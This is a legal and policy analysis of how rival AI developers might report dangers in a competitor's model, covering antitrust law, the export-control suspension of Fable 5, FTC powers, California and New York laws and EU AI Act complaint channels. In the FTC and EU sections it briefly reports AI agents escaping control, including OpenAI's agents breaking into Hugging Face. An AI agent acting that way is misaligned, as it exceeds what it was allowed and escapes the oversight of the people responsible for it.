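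A jury found that Allied Tube had acted partly out of a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe, but still awarded Indian Head $3.8 million in lost profits, before tripling. Allied Tube claimed immunity, arguing that its real aim was to influence the governments that copied the code. The Supreme Court rejected that argument 7–2 because the association had no official authority and people with a financial interest helped make its decisions. The damages covered only sales that Indian Head lost through the code's direct effect on the market, not those it lost because governments adopted the code.

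### Who may judge a competitor

If representatives of Google and OpenAI voted to take an Anthropic model off the market, they would risk a similar lawsuit. Sincerely believing the model was dangerous, or following the body's rules, would not necessarily protect them. This legal risk adds to the practical reasons for a panel made up entirely of independent members.

Employees of rivals could still give evidence and explain their tests, but they should not vote, draft the ruling or choose who hears the case. Every complaint should name the people who helped write it. Two people with no stake in the outcome should check each answer the body gives. This should include informal advice, because an "unofficial" letter ruined Hydrolevel's sales. An appeal should go to people who had no part in the original decision.

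The American Society of Civil Engineers is more accepting of committee members with a stake in the outcome. It considers their participation ethical and valuable if the committee balances the different interests and everyone discloses their own (ASCE, 2011). That can work for boilers, where users, insurers and officials can outnumber the manufacturers. It would be harder with perhaps a dozen frontier developers, some of which own parts of one another. Microsoft holds about 27 per cent of OpenAI, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, so its executives would have an interest in almost any case involving OpenAI or a competitor.

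An AI body with official authority would have more protection, but it would still have to act fairly. The New York Stock Exchange had a duty under federal law to police its members. It made them cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas securities dealers without giving the dealers a reason or a hearing, and the Supreme Court held in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) that antitrust law still applied. The Court did not decide in *Hydrolevel* how it would treat a good-faith safety ruling with reasonable support. A body that heard both sides and published its reasons would have a good defence.

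### The dispute over a safe harbour

Some people want a safe harbour, a rule that guarantees legal protection to companies that meet set conditions. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes several existing tools that Congress or the agencies could adapt.

| Tool | Protection it offers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason for joint research, and damages limited to the actual loss | Leaves out agreements that restrict output |
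| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | An antitrust exemption for exchanging information about cyber threats | May not cover dangers unrelated to hacking |
| Agency guidelines | A statement of what the agencies are unlikely to challenge | Private plaintiffs can still sue |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's opinion of one proposed plan | Takes effort to obtain and covers only that plan |

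Felstead proposes that Congress amend the research act to let companies pause development together after finding a specific danger, for a limited time and subject to review. Anthropic's chief executive asked in September for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies need not wait for an exemption before starting work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also sought a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

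Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Andrew Ferguson, shares his doubts about special treatment for AI companies. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Most of the experts in the Chamber of Commerce's survey opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

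US agencies have had no general guidance on cooperation between competitors since December 2024, when they withdrew guidelines from 2000. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, with a deadline of 24 April, according to the Justice Department. They were still working on it in July, and the experts surveyed in November were still asking for guidance. The old guidelines would not help frontier developers much if restored. Their "safety zone" covered companies with a combined market share of up to 20 per cent, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*, and the leading developers together would almost certainly exceed that.

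The Justice Department is also considering updating the 2014 statement on cyber threats to cover AI. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, offered in September to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. If antitrust law had been stopping them from exchanging jailbreaks, one of them would probably have asked sooner. An updated statement should be enough for that kind of exchange, but a joint pause would probably need either a new law or a government order that each company obeyed separately.

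### The position in Europe

EU law follows similar lines. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but allows those whose benefits meet certain conditions. A 2023 regulation exempts many joint research projects. According to a passage Felstead quotes from it, these projects are most useful when the partners contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities". For competitors, the exemption generally applies only if their combined market share is no more than 25 per cent, and it does not cover agreements to limit output. A joint testing project by the leading developers might therefore need its own justification under Article 101, and a joint pause certainly would.

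Italy's competition authority fined the drug companies Roche and Novartis for jointly exaggerating the risks of treating eye disease with a cheap Roche cancer drug, a use that threatened sales of a much more expensive eye drug. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that an agreement to give regulators, doctors and the public misleading safety information could be illegal without proof of its effects. AI developers that jointly exaggerated the danger of a rival's jailbreak to EU officials could face the same charge. A warning from one company acting alone is not an agreement, but a dominant company that misleads an authority may be abusing its position.

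### Secrets, contracts and false statements

Trade-secret law, like antitrust law, might keep evidence from a government. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists trade secrets among the legal risks of cooperation between developers. The risk is small for a rival that tests a public model, because US trade-secret law punishes theft and breaches of confidence, but a company may generally study a product on sale and report what it finds.

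Secrecy obligations make it harder for people who learned of a danger while working for the developer to report it. Federal law protects someone who reveals a trade secret to an official in confidence, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. No specific federal law prohibits weak safeguards, so an engineer who reports them may not be protected. A new employer that passes on what the engineer knows could also be sued.

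Terms of service are a more immediate problem for rivals. They commonly forbid customers from using a model to build a competing one or bypassing its safeguards, and a safety test can look like both. A developer that suspects a breach can close the tester's account, as Anthropic did to OpenAI in 2025. The tester then cannot check whether a fix works. Congress could solve this by barring developers from enforcing such terms against good-faith tests whose results go to the developer and the government.

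Only careless or dishonest companies should need to worry about liability for false statements. Lying to federal officials about something important is a crime. A developer that sues a rival for disparaging its product generally has to prove that the claim was false, that the rival knew this or was reckless, and that the developer lost money as a result. A rival that reports how often its jailbreak worked and attaches the transcripts faces little legal risk. Telling customers that a competitor's model is unsafe is riskier, because federal false advertising law also covers misleading promotional claims about other companies' products.

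## Who may complain and what powers governments hold

Almost anyone can send a report to an American or European authority, and a company that reports a competitor runs little legal risk. But the company usually has no right to an answer, and making the authority explain what it did with the report is much harder than sending one. The developer generally has better access to the courts than the rival that complained.

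| Regime | May a competitor complain? | Must the authority answer? | What may it order? | Who reviews the order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Yes, informally | No | A licence before foreigners get access | The Commerce Department, and courts on narrow grounds |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Yes | No | An end to unfair or deceptive conduct | A federal appeals court |
| California and New York AI laws | Yes, though neither gives a rival a right to a decision | No | Neither state can stop a model, but both can seek penalties | State courts |
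| EU AI Act | Formally, only if it builds products on the model | In part | Fixes, restriction, withdrawal or recall, and fines | The EU courts |

### The legal basis of the Fable 5 order

The Commerce Department issued the June order under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department's regulations let it tell a company, in a confidential "is informed" letter, that the company now needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductor exports to China. A letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude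 Mythos 5* describes it as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Commerce cited. One covers military-intelligence uses in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But Commerce named no such use in its letter, which applied to people from every country, including US allies. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It fits Fable 5 better, but Commerce would still have had to show that using the model was an export.

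For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relied on the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, if a chip company shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer in Texas, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States.

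The deemed-export rule clearly fits a foreign employee of Anthropic who can copy the model's weights. It fits an ordinary user much less well, because the user sends a prompt, receives an answer and never sees the weights or the code. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, calling this a release is a stretch. Commerce wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The rule also leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. That exclusion weakens the argument that a model's answers count as a release because a foreign company could use them to train an imitation.

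Commerce could argue instead that some of Fable 5's answers are controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and that software for cyberattacks can be such an item. If Fable 5 wrote a working attack for a foreign hacker, the answer might need a licence. But to justify blocking every foreign user, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, which was the point in dispute. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. The House apparently thought existing law did not cover them.

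Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". He thought Commerce was using powers that were not designed for publicly available AI systems. He also questioned whether the order could survive a free-speech challenge, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), for instance, a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

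Fable 5 differs from the professor's programs because Anthropic had kept its code and weights secret. A challenger would probably have to argue that the model's answers, or users' access to them, deserved free-speech protection. Even then the government might win. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, even though the Court assumed that the law affected free speech.

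Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive. On this view, officials who feared that a jailbreak would give foreigners hacking abilities were right to stop access before settling the technical questions. That is a good argument for acting quickly, but it does not establish that a chatbot's answer is an export.

Export law was also a clumsy way to deal with a jailbreak, because it let Commerce demand a licence but not a better filter. It could also apply to Anthropic's customers. Greenberg Traurig warns that a company may be making a deemed export without realising it if its software automatically sends employees' requests to a controlled model and one of those employees is a foreign national.

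### How little a court can review

Companies usually challenge federal orders under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to set aside arbitrary decisions, but the Export Control Reform Act rules out such review. An exporter can ask Commerce to reconsider, but the appeal normally goes to the under secretary in charge of export controls, and the order stays in force during the appeal unless he suspends it.

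In court, the exporter can still argue that the order violates the Constitution or that officials went far beyond their legal powers. Both arguments are hard to win, and in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared the second to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football that rarely succeeds.

Anthropic negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a US legal-technology company, had built its platform on Fable 5 and said it had a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued the order exceeded the export-control statute. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction. Legion filed the case on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls. It then dropped the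 case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its lawyers, Spencer Fane.

If Legion had continued, the government would probably have argued that there was nothing left to decide. Federal courts dismiss such cases as moot. The D.C. Circuit (2007) did so when the State Department stopped automatically refusing an arms exporter's licence applications during his appeal. But officials cannot always end a lawsuit by withdrawing an order. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man keep suing over his place on the No Fly List after the government removed him, because the government had not shown that it would keep him off.

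Because Legion's case ended without a ruling, Commerce could use the same legal theory against another model. Short orders are better for developers than long ones, but they are more likely to expire before a judge can review them.

### The FTC

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business conduct by most companies without deciding whether an AI model's answer is an export. Any competitor can ask it to investigate, but the agency does not have to give the competitor a decision. Under its rules, it acts in the public interest and not to settle private disputes.

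On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, which relays a Reuters report, says the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It says the agency also expected to examine the model evaluator METR. People who raise concerns about a developer may therefore have to answer questions too.

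Two weeks later, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It also asked for marketing material and planned to question top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. None of these reports mentions a complaint by a competitor. When the investigation became public, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

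The FTC can also demand information for a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used this power to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships. It could likewise ask all frontier developers what warnings they had received from rivals and how they had responded.

The FTC must show deception or unfairness to order a change. Deception can include breaking an implied promise, and the agency's proposed policy statement on ideological bias in AI covers both explicit and implicit claims about how well a system works. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A developer that knew a rival's warning was sound and left customers exposed might have acted unfairly under that definition.

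Courts have both upheld and limited this power in data security cases. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue a hotel company whose weak security had exposed guests' payment details. But in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to run a "reasonable" security programme, because the order did not specify what the laboratory had to do or stop doing. An order to maintain "adequate safeguards" on an AI model could fail for the same reason. The FTC would need a more specific order, such as one that named a jailbreak and set a test the repaired model had to pass.

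The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, but it can seek penalties if the company later violates an order. In urgent cases it can ask a federal judge for a temporary injunction. A company can challenge a final order in a federal appeals court. The FTC's powers are therefore more suitable than Commerce's were in June, although few of them can take effect within a day.

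### When an agency does nothing

If officials ignore a rival's warning, the rival usually cannot get a court to intervene. In the leading case, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners awaiting execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the prisoners sued.

The Supreme Court held that an agency's refusal to enforce the law is presumed not to be reviewable by courts. An agency has to decide which violations deserve its limited staff and money, and judges are badly placed to second-guess those choices. An agency that doesn't act also isn't using its power to coerce anyone. The Court compared the agency's refusal to a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges.

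The presumption does not apply if Congress has told the agency when it must act. The Court also left open a possible exception for an agency that adopts a policy so extreme that it abandons its legal duties. Leaving one letter about a jailbreak unanswered would fall far short of such a policy.

A developer ordered to take a model off the market can usually challenge the order, even if only on narrow grounds. But the people a dangerous model might harm and the rival that found the danger generally cannot challenge a decision to leave it on sale.

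A rival could instead petition an agency to make a general rule, for example one setting deadlines for fixing serious jailbreaks. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that judges can review a refusal to make a rule, though they must give the agency great latitude. That petition, which asked for limits on greenhouse gases from new cars, was more than seven years old when the Court ruled. To challenge a refusal in federal court, the rival would need standing, which means showing that the refusal had harmed it and that a ruling could help.

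Congress could require an agency to decide on every properly documented warning by a fixed date. A court could then enforce the deadline without telling the agency what to decide.

### When a competitor can sue directly

A rival can sue without going through an agency if the developer has lied to customers. Federal law allows lawsuits over false advertising, and *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) settled who may bring them.

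Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who promised to return the empty ones. A chip stopped other companies from refilling them. Static Control made replacement chips for the refillers, and it alleged that Lexmark had falsely told them the replacement chips were illegal to use. The Supreme Court unanimously let Static Control's claim go ahead, even though the two companies did not compete directly.

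Under the Court's test, the company that sues must have suffered damage to its sales or commercial reputation. The damage must result directly from the false advertising, normally because it deceived customers into buying elsewhere. A customer who was merely disappointed with the product cannot sue under this law.

Suppose developer A advertises that no known jailbreak works on its model, although rival B has sent it one that does. If B can show that customers chose A's model because of the claim, B can sue for lost profits and ask a judge to stop the advertisement. B could not use the lawsuit to get the model withdrawn. If A said nothing about jailbreaks, or admitted that its safeguards were imperfect, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, B would probably have no claim.

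If B falsely told customers that A's model was unsafe, A would easily meet the *Lexmark* test, because it would have lost sales as a direct result.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 comes closer than any federal statute to giving a rival developer a designated office to complain to. Since January 2026, it has required the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from frontier developers and the public. The office must review reports from frontier developers and may review those from the public. The FRONTIER Act, pending in Congress, would create almost the same arrangement.

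That wording does not limit developers to reporting their own models, so a rival could argue that the office had to read the rival's report, though the office would not have to reply. SB 53 also defines an incident much as the FRONTIER Act does, so a jailbreak that nobody had used would rarely qualify.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. A rival may be able to show from outside that a developer has broken its framework, for instance if the developer released a model without running a test it had promised.

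Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. In August, Anthropic was earning that much about every eight minutes. The law gives officials no power to suspend a model. It protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, and they can sue if their employer punishes them.

A competitor might still be able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a business that has lost money seek an injunction against another company's unlawful conduct. Plaintiffs can often base such a case on a statute they could not enforce directly. A judge would have to decide whether the legislature meant to prevent suits based on SB 53 when it left the law's penalties to the attorney general.

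New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the Act gives competitors no right to sue.

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in 2025, which would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The amendments of early 2026 removed the ban, which was the one provision under which a rival's warning might have led directly to a model's withdrawal.

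State attorneys general can also enforce general consumer protection laws, which don't depend on a definition of a safety incident. A coalition of them was investigating OpenAI by June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). Engadget reports that eight of them sued the company in October. A competitor can send evidence to an attorney general, who is free to ignore it.

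The federal government may still override the states' AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. A draft bill in June would have blocked state rules on developing models for three years, according to Chamberlain Hrdlicka. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so developers have to comply unless Congress or a court intervenes.

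### Complaints under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a formal complaint procedure for general-purpose models, meant for customers. A "downstream provider", a company that builds an AI system on somebody else's model, can complain that the model's developer has broken its duties. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lists those duties, which include reporting serious incidents. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale dangers.

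Amazon could use this channel if it sold a product in Europe that was built on Claude. Reselling access to Claude might not be enough. Competing with Anthropic would not by itself entitle OpenAI to use it. This rule favours complainants that depend on the model, and so have something to lose from a false alarm, but it excludes some of the people best able to find a flaw.

The complainant must identify itself, explain why it qualifies and give the Commission enough information to assess the alleged breach. The Commission promises confidentiality, but a developer defending itself can see the file, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A small company may not want to accuse the supplier its product depends on.

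The same article describes two other channels. Any person or company can complain about an AI system that the Commission's AI Office supervises, such as one built by the developer of the underlying model, which probably includes a company's own chatbot. But this channel excludes complaints about the duties of model developers, including the duty to reduce systemic risks. The other channel is an anonymous tool for people who work with a developer, which suits an engineer better than a rival company.

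A competitor without a formal right to complain can still send its evidence to the AI Office, which can act on information from any source. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the office learned of some escapes by AI agents from the press. A rival's transcripts would be at least as useful as those press reports.

The competitor could also write to the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the office a "qualified alert" with its reasons. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter but doesn't have to. An alert from independent experts would be harder to dismiss than a complaint from a competitor.

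Even a downstream provider has only a limited right to an answer. The AI Office will tell it if the complaint is ineligible or outside the office's remit. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to hear the complainant before dropping formal proceedings it opened because of the complaint, but this does not help if the Commission never opens proceedings. Complainants have stronger rights under EU competition law. Before the Commission rejects a complaint, it explains its reasons to a complainant with a legitimate interest and gives them a chance to respond.

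### What the European Commission can order

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules against model developers only since 2 August 2026, so it could not have used them during the Fable 5 dispute in June. Its main powers appear in four articles of the Act:

- European Commission's *Article 91* lets it demand documents and information by a set date.
- European Commission's *Article 92* lets it test a model or appoint independent experts to do so.
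- European Commission's *Article 93* lets it request safety measures, or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- European Commission's *Article 101* lets it fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer that ignores a request made under the third power can be fined. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €50 billion would be €1.5 billion. The Commission can also make a developer's promises binding, whereas Anthropic's promises to the US government after the June shutdown were voluntary.

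The implementing regulation, adopted in July, sets out the procedure. The Commission can ask for the same access that the developer's employees have, including to the weights. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the testers' work. When it chooses outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with any model developer in at least the previous 12 months. Few rivals' employees would pass that check, but they could still supply the finding for independent experts to test.

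The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if there is both an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and evidence that at first sight shows a breach of the Act. For the most advanced models, the risk and the breach will often occur together, because failing to control a systemic risk is itself a breach.

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned the safety of advanced models, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the number of incidents and which ones had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible,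 told ECO that the companies had reported incidents but that her officials still lacked an overall picture. She said requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow.

The Act's reach over unreleased models is less certain. Some lawyers think it covers only models on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If the courts accept the official's reading, the Commission could act after an escape but would have little power to prevent one.

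Amendments adopted in July, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave the AI Office more power over the AI systems it supervises. PPC Land reports that the office can now inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. The office may therefore be able to put pressure on a company faster over its chatbot than over the model underneath it.

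### Proportionality and its American counterparts

A developer can ask the EU courts to cancel a Commission order on the ground that it is disproportionate. The judges check, among other things, whether a milder measure would have worked as well, but in practice they give officials considerable leeway on technical questions. In *Fedesa* (1990), a challenge to a ban on giving certain hormones to livestock, the Court of Justice said that where lawmakers have wide discretion, it would strike down a measure only if it was manifestly inappropriate.

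*Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002) is a closer guide to unproven dangers. The EU had banned an antibiotic in animal feed because it might make bacteria resistant to drugs used in people. The court upheld the ban and said that authorities may act before a risk has become reality, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. A jailbreak that a laboratory had reproduced, with an expert account of the harm it could cause, would probably meet that standard, while an unsupported claim over the telephone probably would not.

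Developers also have a right to be heard. Article 94 of the AI Act, which appears in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, gives them the protections in *Article 18 Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019). The authority must state its exact grounds and explain how to appeal. It must normally hear the developer before acting, but in an urgent case it can act at once and hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards. Before a fine, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

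Going to court does not automatically suspend an order. To get a suspension, the developer has to show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment, and EU judges rarely treat financial loss as irreparable. A developer could therefore win its case years after its model had lost its commercial lead.

US law has no general test of proportionality. The nearest equivalent is review for arbitrariness under the Administrative Procedure Act. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the government had scrapped a rule requiring cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court rejected the decision, partly because officials had not considered requiring airbags alone. An American agency must therefore explain its decisions and consider obvious alternatives, but it does not have to choose the mildest one that works.

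Congress exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, so no judge could have conducted that review under the Act in the dispute over Fable 5. The review would suit such a dispute, because a judge could ask why Commerce cut off every foreigner instead of limiting the model's work on software security.

The constitutional right to due process still applies. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, how far another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the government's interests. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit applied this test to a national-security order by President Obama that forced a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. The court held that the company should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before the order was issued.

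Anthropic could have compared itself to Ralls, since the government had given it only verbal evidence. Commerce would have answered that Ralls lost property it already owned, whereas nobody has a right to export. Commerce could also have argued that there was no time for a hearing. Courts have accepted such arguments since at least 1908, when the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy spoiled poultry and hear the owner afterwards. But a later hearing helps a developer only if it comes promptly, and export-control law does not guarantee one.

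### Developers abroad and published weights

All these powers are weaker against a developer in another country. US export controls can stop an American company from supplying foreigners, but they cannot make Moonshot AI in China fix its Kimi model. The US government would have to restrict what comes into the country instead. The Commerce Department has separate powers over communications technology from foreign adversaries, and in 2024 it used them to ban US sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It could try to ban a Chinese developer's app or paid service in the same way, but the model would remain available outside the US.

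The EU's AI Act covers any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Most foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission can threaten a company that wants European customers, but it would struggle to collect a fine from one with no staff or assets in the EU.

Published model weights are even harder to control. US export rules generally exempt software that its maker has already made widely available, as the Harvard Law Review essay explains. The Commerce Department could narrow the exemption, as it did in 2020 for files for 3D-printing guns. However, an order issued after publication achieves little. In 2013 the State Department told the company Defense Distributed to take its gun files offline, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times, and copies continued to circulate.

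The government and the company were still in court a decade later. By then, officials argued that the claims against the State Department were moot because it no longer regulated the files, according to *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (W.D. Tex. 2023).

The EU exempts some open models from paperwork, but not those that pose systemic risks. The Commission could ask the developer of such a model to withdraw it. To limit the use of existing copies, authorities would have to deal with other companies, such as websites that host copies, cloud services that run the model and businesses that sell products built on it. The police would deal with a criminal running a private copy.

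When the developer is Chinese, American officials may get further by talking to Beijing. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel connects governments, so an American company that found a danger in a Chinese model would presumably have to persuade US officials to raise it. Chinese officials could then press the developer for a fix, though the channel wouldn't give either government the power to order one in the other's country.
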